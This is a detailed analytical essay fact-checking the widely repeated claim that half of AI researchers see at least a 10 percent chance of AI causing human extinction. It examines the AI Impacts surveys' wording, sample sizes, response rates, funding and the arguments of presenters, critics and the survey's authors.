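| Max Tegmark, TIME | 25 April | Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction | Drops control and disempowerment |

Holt's version is the most accurate because it matches the outcomes question. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin answered, "I don't know!" and returned to the airplane analogy.

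Harris and Raskin corrected one fault in the talk but introduced two others in an essay for The New York Times, which they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The essay opens with the airplane comparison and includes the words "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the talk had left out, so at least one of the three must have known the full wording by then. The Center released the podcast on the day the essay appeared, and the podcast's page still mentioned only extinction.

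But they also wrote that over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies had been asked in the survey, and that half of those surveyed had put the chance at 10 percent or more. A reader would reasonably have concluded that more than 350 researchers gave that answer. The figure of 700 comes from the 738 conference authors who answered at least part of the survey, most of whom never received the question. Only 81 people, or 11 percent of the 738, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

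Harris may have heard that the sample was small before he put his name to the essay, which made it sound more than four times as large. The Daily Beast reported that the essay came out weeks after Swisher had confronted him with the figure of around 150 responses, but the Daily Beast's chronology is unreliable.

The essay also introduced an error about the cause of the catastrophe. The three wrote of a danger from future AI systems in general and did not mention human inability to control them. The general extinction question covered that broader danger and had a median of 5 percent, while the 10 percent figure came from the question that specified this inability.

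Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made the same substitution in TIME a month later and left out disempowerment as well. He compared AI to an approaching asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. He may have taken the number from the talk or the essay. But AI Impacts had published the survey eight months earlier, and anyone who followed AI risk could have found the figure there, so not every use of it can be attributed to the talk.

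The Daily Beast reports that Anne Applebaum of The Atlantic and Mehdi Hasan of MSNBC shared the essay without criticism, while Applebaum's colleague Charlie Warzel called it "bananas". Those who shared it passed on both the disempowerment clause and the inflated sample.

The headline of BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* left out the most of the original claim. BroBible covers sports and popular culture, and its article took its quotations from the talk and from interviews with the presenters. The article quotes Harris's full sentence, including the 10 percent, but the headline says only that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Taken literally, the headline may understate the result, since three quarters of those who answered the outcomes question gave an extremely bad outcome some chance above zero. But without the 10 percent, it will sound to most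 readers as if half of the field expects AI to kill everyone, which is not what Harris said or the survey found.

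## What the presenters, the fact-checkers and the survey's authors said

Critics began publishing checks of the extinction figure in April 2023, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered most of their objections at length in October 2025. Both sides accept that 162 people answered the control question and that 81 of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. They disagree about how far anyone can generalise from those respondents and how carefully a public warning has to describe them.

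### The presenters' case

Many people assume that if AI were dangerous, the researchers who build it would be worried, and Harris and Raskin used the figure to show that many of them are. The New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) moves directly from the survey to the technology companies "caught in a race" to put all of humanity on the plane. The writers complain that a few companies are imposing a risk on everyone else. That complaint doesn't depend on the share being exactly half, so showing only that the figure is imprecise doesn't answer it. If a third of the engineers had doubts, passengers would still have good reason to ask for an inspection.

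Harris has also argued that the potential loss is too great. In 2023 he told Glenn Beck that his mother had died of cancer. If an AI could have cured her but the world would go extinct a year later, he said, "I wouldn't take that trade". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of his most persistent critics, quotes the remark in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Techdirt, 2026) and treats it as an argument against looking to AI for help with cancer. Harris was making the narrower point that no benefit is worth an irreversible catastrophe. But his example makes the choice too easy because it treats extinction as certain. Someone who would refuse that trade could still accept a small chance of disaster in return for large benefits, and most of the survey's respondents had a small chance in mind.

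Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, defended the Future of Life Institute's open letter on the grounds that a warning has to be short and people have to notice it. In *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal, he said the aim was to draw attention and give legislation a chance to catch up. Harris has similar hopes for *The AI Doc*, and told the Associated Press that he wanted the film to do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Its producers chose the subject after watching "The A.I. Dilemma".

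Few speakers could explain how a survey assigned its questions without losing their audience, but brevity is a weaker excuse for leaving out the disempowerment clause, which the Times essay fitted into a six-word parenthesis. In a Twitter thread promoting the talk, Harris posted a picture of a crashed airplane and wrote that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", without the clause, though it would have fitted in a tweet.

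The presenters' last argument is that society waited too long to deal with social media and would repeat the mistake by waiting for certainty about AI. No survey could provide that certainty anyway, since nobody can observe how often advanced AI leads to extinction. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't justify describing the evidence inaccurately. Melanie Mitchell, who disputed the figure, also wanted more transparency and accountability from technology companies, and correcting the claim about the survey would not have delayed either.

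Harris told Kara Swisher, "Don't trust one survey", which suggests that the figure was never his main reason for concern. He had already heard the same worry in private phone calls with friends in the labs. Those calls make his alarm easier to understand, but his audience couldn't check them. The survey was the only evidence of researchers' opinions that they could have looked up, if he had named it.

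### The fact-checkers

Mitchell made the simplest objection, which was that Harris and others were presenting the 81 people who had given that answer as half of all AI researchers. After checking the claim on her blog, she wrote that she was "not convinced". That verdict fits the evidence well, because the survey shows neither that half of all AI researchers hold this view nor that fewer than half do.

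Some people who took AI risk seriously had similar doubts. In a forum discussion of Max Tegmark's TIME article, one commenter called his version of the claim misleading because only 17 percent of those invited had taken the survey. Another agreed that writers should mention the response rate, but doubted that a higher one would have changed the result and suggested betting on it. The first commenter, who hadn't known what AI Impacts did to limit bias, then became more inclined to think the sample was representative.

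Weiss-Blatt (2023) went much further. On 26 April, in *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, she announced her Techdirt article as a "detailed breakdown" of the talk and the survey. In the article, Techdirt printed the word "FALSE" in capitals. She objected to the small sample, the undefined "disempowerment" and the lack of a deadline. She also quoted a podcast in which the interviewer asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to results that varied so much with the wording of the question and with where respondents had studied. Grace answered that "things can be very noisy, and still some good evidence" if one averages them, to which Weiss-Blatt responded, "Good evidence? Not really."

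The claim that she calls false combines statements from the talk and the Times essay. She writes that the talk mentioned the survey three times, but the words she quotes about "over 700 top academics and researchers" come from the essay. She is right about the essay, which inflated the sample and described the respondents as top academics and researchers although, as she points out, some were students. In the talk, Harris generalised from a small sample without saying so. That makes his claim unproven, but she doesn't have the data to show that it is false.

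Weiss-Blatt also accused the presenters of distracting people from "the real issues", which she said included deepfakes, false information, bias, cybersecurity and secrecy. Other researchers made similar criticisms of the wider debate. In GU Journal, the computer scientist Moa Johansson asked for more attention to fake information, scams and political influence campaigns, and saw no imminent risk of extinction from language models. The charge of distraction is a reasonable criticism of the extinction figure, but it is less fair to the talk as a whole, because Harris and Raskin spent much of their hour on cloned voices, automated scams and the collapse of trust.

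Mathias Sundin published his fact-check for Warp News on 9 May. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called it "worth reading" the next day. Sundin described the claim as a factoid, an invented or assumed statement that people present as fact, and wrote that it had been spreading since the end of 2022. If so, it was circulating months before the talk, which only made it better known.

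Sundin summarised the claim he was checking as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us". Harris never said that, and by leaving out the percentage Sundin made the claim far easier to refute. His headline includes the 10 percent, but it states flatly that half of AI researchers don't hold this belief. The survey cannot establish that claim or its opposite.

### The requests for correction

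Weiss-Blatt asked The New York Times to correct the essay and TIME to correct Tegmark's article, which had come out the day before hers. She had a strong case against the Times, because the number of people who answered a question is a matter of fact. She also had a good case against TIME, because fewer than half of the respondents answered 10 percent or more on the survey question closest to Tegmark's wording.

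Neither publication appears to have made a correction. A copy of the Times essay on the Tällberg Foundation's website still has the sentence about "over 700" people, although the copy might not include later changes. When Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject in April 2026, she again said the talk contained misinformation and mentioned no correction. The Center for Humane Technology could have changed its own podcast page without asking an editor, but the original sentence was still there in March 2026.

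Meanwhile, people kept rewording the figure. GU Journal reported that critics had called the survey too small and unscientific, but in the same passage it described Tegmark as saying that half of all AI researchers put the risk at "approximately ten percent". Tegmark had written "at least", so the magazine had turned the lowest answer in the upper half of responses into an estimate shared by half the field.

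### The "four percent response rate"

The facts can settle two disputes. The first is over Sundin's 4 percent response rate, which he calculated by dividing the number of answers to the control question by all 4,271 invitations. This counts everyone who never saw the question as having declined to answer it.

The 2023 survey shows the problem with this method. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people that year, and 661 answered the control question. Sundin's method would put the response rate at about 3 percent, lower than in 2022, even though four times as many people answered. AI Impacts could lower it further by writing more versions of each question and dividing the same respondents among them.

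The AI Impacts FAQ cites a different survey that, according to Grace, did have a 4 percent response rate. A team at University College London ran it and got answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. Critics can fairly call the 2022 survey's 17 percent response rate low and its 162 answers a small sample, but neither criticism makes its response rate 4 percent.

### Who paid for the survey

The second dispute is about money and motives. Weiss-Blatt's article lists the organisations that supported AI Impacts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that MIRI received and managed money for AI Impacts. Yudkowsky is known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Other support came from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Survival and Flourishing Fund,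 all of which were interested in the long-term risks of AI. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had donated earlier.

The FTX Future Fund, crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, also pledged up to $250,000 in June 2022 for a new round of the survey. AI Impacts at first thanked the fund for paying. After FTX went bankrupt, AI Impacts changed the acknowledgement to thank the fund for its encouragement and explain that the money had not come as expected. Weiss-Blatt emphasizes the connection, but an unpaid pledge is weak evidence of influence.

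In the FAQ, Grace agrees that people should ask where a researcher's money comes from, but she doubts that it mattered here. She writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money, about $100,000, went to respondents. The team paid about 2,000 people $50 each so that the survey wouldn't draw only the most interested. She argues that it would be strange to spend that much on reducing bias and then feel obliged to donors to reintroduce it.

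This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts adjusted the results for its donors. Weiss-Blatt names the donors but doesn't point to any question or result that their money changed. Grace's first argument is weaker than her second. Easy funding protects a researcher from the wishes of any one donor, but less so if all the likely donors want to hear the same thing.

Weiss-Blatt also objects to the survey team's own beliefs, which Grace's reply about funders doesn't address. Grace has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity (!!)", and Ben Weinstein-Raun had spent years at MIRI. Weiss-Blatt compares them to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Strong beliefs can affect how people word a question even without a donor's influence. One person who took the survey complained on Twitter that the wording made it "obvious" that the team was "not interested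 in an unbiased answer".

AI Impacts did well on openness, which is the best protection against this kind of bias. It published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers, which Weiss-Blatt used for her own analysis. It also published results that were inconvenient for anyone trying to raise an alarm, including that 59 percent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI were largely due to misunderstandings of the research. The team's opinions are a good reason to read the wording of the questions closely, which anyone can do, but they don't show that the answers are wrong.

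Weiss-Blatt called it "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. Grace replies that a journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey. The 2022 results have since appeared in a journal too, alongside those from 2023. The suggestion that the survey was unfit to publish has turned out to be wrong, though peer review can't establish whether the respondents are right about the future.

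In 2026 Weiss-Blatt also reported that the Future of Life Institute had given the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk from AI. She argued that *The AI Doc* was wrong to present Harris as between the pessimists and the optimists. Viewers of the film had good reason to want to know about the funding, but it has no bearing on how many people answered the survey question in 2022.

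### Grace's defence

AI Impacts published Grace's FAQ on 31 October 2025, two and a half years after the first fact-checks. She writes that criticisms of the method seem to come mostly from basic misunderstandings. She says almost everyone answered questions about extinction, not just a handful of people, as critics had claimed. AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question in 2023, and a reader who looked up only one would miss about three quarters of the respondents.

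Most of Grace's figures are from the 2023 survey, and her answers don't all apply to the 2022 survey, which Harris cited. In 2022 only 311 of the 738 respondents, or 42 percent, answered either extinction question. Grace also writes that hardly anyone dropped out, since 95 percent of respondents reached the last page in 2023, but in 2022 only 73 percent did. She says the complaint about size may have been meant for the earlier survey, and adds that 738 people was "also pretty large". That is true of the survey as a whole, but Mitchell, Weiss-Blatt and Sundin, who wrote before the 2023 survey took place, were right that few people had answered the question behind Harris's figure.

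Grace also defends her own headline result, which differs from the number in the talk: the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar. She combines the different versions of the question to reach it. If one random group puts the risk within a hundred years at 5 percent or more, and another puts the risk from a loss of control alone at 5 percent or more, then the researchers as a whole should put the risk from every cause over all time at 5 percent or more too, because it can't be smaller than either.

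Harris could apply the same reasoning to his own figure. If half of the respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster from a loss of control, then at least half should see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster from AI in general. But the median answer to the general extinction question was only 5 percent. Grace said in 2022 that the gap might be due to chance. Whatever the cause, the answers to both questions support the 5 percent figure, so using it would have been safer against fact-checkers' objections.

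Grace, the survey's lead author, doesn't mention Harris or the talk in the FAQ, but one of the weaknesses she concedes applies directly to his claim. She writes that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading if many respondents were thinking of other catastrophes, which puts her closer to the fact-checkers than to the presenters on this point.

### Named insiders in 2025 and 2026

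Since the talk, people who share the presenters' worry have come to rely less on a single survey figure. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, cites researchers' estimates more carefully than Harris did, using the wording of the survey's outcomes question, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Most of the page, though, consists of statements by well-known scientists, some of whom give their own probability of extinction or a similar disaster.

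By September 2026 researchers inside the labs were making such statements publicly. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His estimate is a stronger claim than anything in the 2022 survey, which set no deadline and did not ask about extinction alone. As someone building the technology, he also fits Harris's image of the worried engineer better than an anonymous conference author does.

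Relying on named experts also has problems. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. It is hard to make that accusation against people who filled in an anonymous form in 2022. Sources also report different estimates for the same person. Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10 to 20 percent, while the book's website quotes him as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. Even a long list of experts can't show how common a view is, because whoever compiles it decides whom to include. A survey is still needed to measure that, whatever the faults of this one.

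### The remaining disagreements

Grace and the fact-checkers largely agree on the wording, at least that it should mention disempowerment, as Harris himself did in the Times. They disagree about how much the choice of question matters. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked. Harris's "half" is at the top of that range. Weiss-Blatt sees such variation as a reason to ignore the results, while Grace thinks it is why surveys should ask the question in several ways and report all the results.

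The disagreement about representativeness is harder to resolve, because it concerns people who didn't answer. Grace finds it implausible that the median was 5 percent because worried researchers responded in greater numbers. Margaret Mitchell, a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who checked the claim), ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or keener to have their voices heard. The University College London survey offers a comparison from outside AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to learn whether the public debate, which they describe as dominated by a few powerful voices, reflects what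 researchers think.

Such numbers may be unreliable even if the sample is perfect. Grace admits that the respondents' predictions differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate. She also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted similarly, an answer of 5 percent might mean little more than "unlikely".

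Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also says she knows of only one study that found the effect. Her third argument is that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. If the numbers were just a slip, more thought should have lowered them. The first argument is convincing as far as typing mistakes go. The third is less convincing, because people who are already worried about a subject tend to think about it more.

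Grace draws a more modest conclusion from the survey than Harris, who gave his audience the 10 percent figure and asked whether they would board the plane. She writes in the FAQ that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the survey shows this is wrong. In remarks carried by OODA Loop, she told a reporter that the precise number matters less than the fact that researchers broadly see a real risk. That conclusion would hold even if the true median were 3 percent. The philosopher Émile Torres said in the same OODA Loop report that there was no need to panic just yet.

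## Whether the answers were about extinction

Harris told his audience that humans might "go extinct". The respondents had given a single number that covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". There is little evidence about what they had in mind, so it is hard to tell how far his sentence departs from their views.

### Futures in which people survive

Katja Grace explains the longer wording in the AI Impacts FAQ by saying that she was interested in scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, not only those in which everyone dies. On this view, a world where people survive but can never again decide anything important belongs in the same category as extinction.

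Because of the word "similarly", a coup or decades of bad government would not qualify if people could later recover. But the question included no examples, so respondents had to decide for themselves which futures were bad enough.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and some of these might count as disempowerment without extinction. In one, people lose much of their say in decisions to powerful AI systems that are pursuing the wrong goals. This would clearly count if it went far enough and nobody could reverse it. In another, automation leaves most people economically powerless. This one is harder to classify because the extinction questions were about the whole human species, and the owners of the machines would presumably still be in charge. The same doubt applies to a dictator who uses AI to control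 a population forever. One respondent might include such a future and another leave it out, and nobody could tell from their percentages which had done so.

AI Impacts made the disempowerment clause easy to forget. Its 2022 results put the control question under the heading "Extinction from human failure to control AI", and the journal article has a section called "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" The full wording came further on, but many people don't read that far. Gizmodo reported the 2023 results as a 5 percent chance that AI will become uncontrollable and "wipe out humanity". That leaves out disempowerment and mixes up two questions, since the median for a loss of control was 10 percent.

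### Why the narrower danger got the higher number

In 2022 the median answer was 10 percent for the control question and only 5 percent for the general extinction question, even though the general question also covered catastrophes in which people kept control of the AI, such as a terrorist group using it to engineer a virus.

AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One is chance, since the group randomly assigned the control question may have contained more pessimists. Grace and colleagues give a 2022 mean of 15.7 percent for the general question and 20.5 percent for the control question, a gap of 4.8 points. Answers varied so widely, and the groups were so small, that chance alone would produce a gap of about 5.4 points or more one time in twenty. The observed gap is slightly smaller than that, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the 2022 result taken by itself.

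The other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging likelihood by how well something fits a picture they already have. Humans losing control of their machines fits a familiar story better than "future AI advances" does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same mistake among professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario could not happen without the suspension.

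Both explanations are reasons not to quote only the higher figure. If chance caused the gap, the 10 percent is partly luck, and a speaker who always picks the higher of two noisy results will exaggerate on average. If the heuristic caused it, the 10 percent includes a reasoning error, and respondents might have given a lower number if they had thought of a loss of control as one danger among several.

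Another reading is more favorable to Harris. The general question is so vague that some respondents may not have thought about losing control, while the control question reminded them. In that case the 5 percent is too low, and the 10 percent is closer to what they would say on reflection. The results don't show whether the control question gave respondents a useful reminder or a misleading story.

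The wording of the control question might also have contributed. AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the catastrophe, and a respondent could take the inability for granted and estimate only the chance that it would lead to catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humans will fail to control AI, and a 10 percent chance that such a failure would end in extinction or disempowerment. If they read the question this way, they would answer 10 percent to it and, if they saw no other danger from AI, 5 percent to the general question, without contradicting themselves. Nobody knows how many people read it this way, but Harris's version would overstate the risk seen by those who did.

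### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to the original two conferences. This time 2,778 authors responded, nearly four times as many as in 2022. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results afterwards. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the findings in October 2025.

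About 95 percent of the respondents answered an extinction question this time. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team added a third version, which repeated the general question but ended with "within the next 100 years". Each respondent received one of the three versions at random, as well as the outcomes question.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
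|---|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Outcomes question (chance of "extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The article once describes the answers to the extinction questions as "greater than 10%", but its abstract and charts use "at least", which matches the table. The difference matters because so many people choose exactly 10%.

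Harris's "half" was still roughly correct. About 340 of the 661 people who answered the control question put the chance at 10 percent or more, and the mean was within about a percentage point of the 2022 figure. By then the respondents had lived through the launch of ChatGPT, the open letter calling for a pause and months of public argument about extinction, but their answers to this question show little sign that these events changed their minds.

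The gap between the control question and the general question also appeared again, though it was smaller, at 3.2 points between the means. With this many answers, a gap that size would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. So the wording of the control question probably does push answers up, but not very far. The share of people answering 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent, but that crossed the halfway mark, so the median jumped from 5 to 10. The doubled median overstates the effect, since the mean rose by about a fifth.

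Harris's choice of question therefore mattered less than his critics thought. In response to the general question from 2023, nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment.

### The missing deadline

Another complaint about the 2022 survey was that its extinction questions had no time limit. The version with a deadline helps address this. Its mean answer for the next 100 years was almost nine-tenths of the mean for the version without one. If the groups that answered the two versions were alike, respondents put most of the danger within a century. That fits their other forecasts, which together gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

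The deadline may also have had little effect because respondents paid little attention to it. At least some noticed it, since the share answering 10 percent or more was six points lower with the deadline, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. AI Impacts did not try a deadline on the control question, so what Harris's figure would be for this century remains a guess, though it probably wouldn't be far lower.

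### What did not hold up

On the outcomes question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 percent. When Lester Holt said "nearly half" on NBC in March 2023, he matched the earlier 48 percent, but the phrase would have been out of date by the end of that year.

The 9 percent for an extremely bad outcome is also oddly low, since the mean answers to the three extinction questions were between 14 and 19 percent. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both sound extremely bad, so an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as either. The outcomes question also told people to assume that the advanced machines would exist, which should have raised their answers. Chance differences between the groups can't explain the gap, because nearly everyone answered both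 kinds of question.

The question format may explain the difference. A person who has to divide 100 points among five outcomes has to leave some for the good ones, while a person typing into an empty box can enter any number. Or some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Someone who expects machines to take over and treat people kindly could give a high answer to an extinction question and still count that future as "on balance good", so "go extinct" would be a very poor summary of that person's answer.

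Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or similar disempowerment, because the answers to the questions had similar medians. This inference is fairly weak because the means are so far apart, and even if it were correct, it would not separate extinction from disempowerment.

Wording affected the survey's forecasts about timing much more than its answers about extinction. Respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being capable of every *task* by 2047, but of every *occupation* only by 2116, almost seventy years later, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

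### How much of the probability was for extinction itself

Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and adds that there is "some evidence that the fraction is low". In written comments, some respondents mentioned other outcomes, some of which were in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. Grace also says that, anecdotally, AI researchers tend to express more concern about other problems than about extinction.

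This evidence is suggestive at best. Only a random subset of respondents received the open questions, and Grace doesn't say how many of them mentioned other outcomes. People who meant plain extinction also had less reason to explain themselves. But her concession deserves some weight because she has argued publicly that AI could well destroy humanity, and a survey showing fear of literal extinction would better support that argument.

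The ratings of eleven scenarios give a slightly different impression. When the researchers ranked the scenarios by how many people found them extremely concerning, powerful AI systems reducing the role of humans in decisions came near the bottom. An AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came higher. So disempowerment did not clearly stand out among the respondents' fears either. However, these ratings mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, and neither of these two scenarios had to be permanent.

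In 2022, Karger and colleagues, whose forecasting study the journal article cites, asked only about the chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among their AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts' figure is lower than the 5 percent that AI Impacts found for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, which would make sense if part of that 5 percent was for disempowerment. But the experts were a different and much smaller group, and the uncertainty range for their median was about 0.5 to 10 percent, so the comparison is only weak evidence of that.

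The share of respondents who fit Harris's sentence depends heavily on how much of their answer they meant for literal extinction, which is unknown. In both years, the middle half of the answers to the control question spanned 29 percentage points, so about a quarter of the respondents must have answered 29 percent or more. If everyone had meant half of their answer for extinction, those people would still see more than a 10 percent chance of it, and Harris's sentence would be true of between a quarter and a half of the respondents. If everyone had meant only a tenth of their answer for extinction, the sentence would be true only of people who had answered 100 percent.

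AI Impacts could largely settle the question by asking respondents about extinction and disempowerment separately. It surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace published the FAQ in October 2025.

With a small change, Harris could have said accurately that half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans will lose control of AI and end up extinct or permanently powerless. The 2022 and 2023 answers both support that. He could also have said that most respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of such an outcome, which was true for every version of the question in both years. Either sentence would still have been alarming, without telling the audience that the researchers had given these odds for extinction alone.

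## Whether the respondents speak for AI researchers

Harris made a claim about half of "AI researchers", and his evidence was 162 answers to the control question. Those answers could misrepresent the field if the question happened to go to unusually worried people, if the invitations missed parts of the field, or if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

Sampling error is the smallest of these problems. The margin of error for 162 answers is about 8 percentage points either way. The 2023 survey had a margin of less than 4 points and gave almost the same result, so the half that Harris cited was not an accident of a small sample. But a larger survey reduces only sampling error. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, they will be overrepresented in a larger survey too.

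### Who counts as an AI researcher

Nobody keeps a list of AI researchers, so O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the University College London survey, built their own from a large archive of preprints. They found 165,226 people who had authored papers in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. Some were scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and some were social scientists who study it. Leaving these people out would make the field smaller, while adding engineers who build AI products but never publish would make it larger. The size of the group that "half of AI researchers" refers to therefore depends on how the field is defined.

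AI Impacts used a narrower definition in 2022, inviting only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. This prevented Grace's team from picking people whose opinions it already knew. But it also excluded language and computer vision researchers who published only at their own field's conferences, and anyone whose company kept their work secret.

The 2023 survey partly tested whether the choice of conferences mattered. AI Impacts added venues that included AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics, and the medians for the general extinction question and the control question did not change. So the result doesn't seem specific to NeurIPS and ICML, though all six venues are mainly for technical work.

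Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained to Scientific American that the longer list still left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. Both are far smaller than NeurIPS, so adding them would probably not have moved the median much. Her objection is stronger if people treat the survey as expert opinion on AI's dangers, because researchers at those two conferences study AI's effects on society and most machine learning researchers do not. One defender of the survey largely granted this in a comment on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, writing that the respondents were experts in machine learning and that few had thought at length about its long-term effects.

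### What the other 83 percent could change

Non-response leaves far more room for error. Of every 100 people AI Impacts invited in 2022, about 17 took part. Suppose half of those 17 would have put the chance at 10 percent or more, in line with the answers to the control question. If none of the other 83 would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 9 percent, and if all of them would have, it would be about 91 percent. The survey's answers alone can't narrow that range.

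Neither extreme is believable, because each would require all the non-respondents to agree. If, more realistically, the non-respondents were moderately less worried and 30 percent of them would have answered 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 30, or about 33 percent. In that case, Harris would have had to say "a third of AI researchers" instead of half.

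The table shows the result under other assumptions. The last column compares the response rate of worried people, meaning those who would answer 10 percent or more, with that of everyone else.

| Non-respondents who would answer 10% or more | Share of everyone invited | Response rate of the worried, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | About 11 times as high |
| 20% | 25% | 3 times as high |
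| 30% | 33% | Twice as high |
| 40% | 42% | 1.4 times as high |
| 50% | 50% | The same |
| 60% | 58% | 0.7 times as high |
| 100% | 91% | About a tenth as high |

The last column shows that if the true share is a third, worried researchers must have been twice as likely as the others to respond. That is a large difference for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk, but it is not absurd.

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, and commenters on its announcement argued about whether the respondents were representative. One sceptic pointed out that leading medical journals such as JAMA and the BMJ ask for response rates of at least 60 percent. The sceptic had defended the survey to a computer science professor, who replied that the results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues. Another commenter, who defended the survey, asked for numbers. About 40 percent of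 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, but if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the share among all researchers would be about 20 percent. The survey's defender thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the largest gaps AI Impacts could measure between groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 to 1.

If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 40 percent rather than Harris's half, and if they were less likely to respond by the same ratio, it would be 60 percent. That seems a sensible starting range, but the ratio comes from demographic groups, and people's views on AI could affect their willingness to take a survey about AI more than their employer does.

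The control question came near the end of the 2022 questionnaire, and only 536 people got that far, so its response rate was 13 percent rather than 17. This widens the extremes to 6 and 94 percent but lowers the 33 percent in the worked example by only about a point.

### Evidence that the bias is small

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives her evidence against a large bias. Most of that evidence comes from 2023, though the team recruited people in much the same way in both years.

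Grace first points out that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction. The $50 payment also gave people a reason to respond that was unrelated to their opinions. Some recipients could have guessed the subject from the organisations named in the email, so in 2022 Grace varied these, using combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and no organisation at all. Each version had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before repeated reminders raised the total to about 17 percent. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email. Still, if MIRI's name had attracted large numbers of worried people, she would probably have noticed.

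Hardly anyone dropped out of the 2023 survey after starting to answer. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and of those, only the third mentioned extinction. If the topic of extinction drove unconcerned researchers away, more of them should have quit when they reached it.

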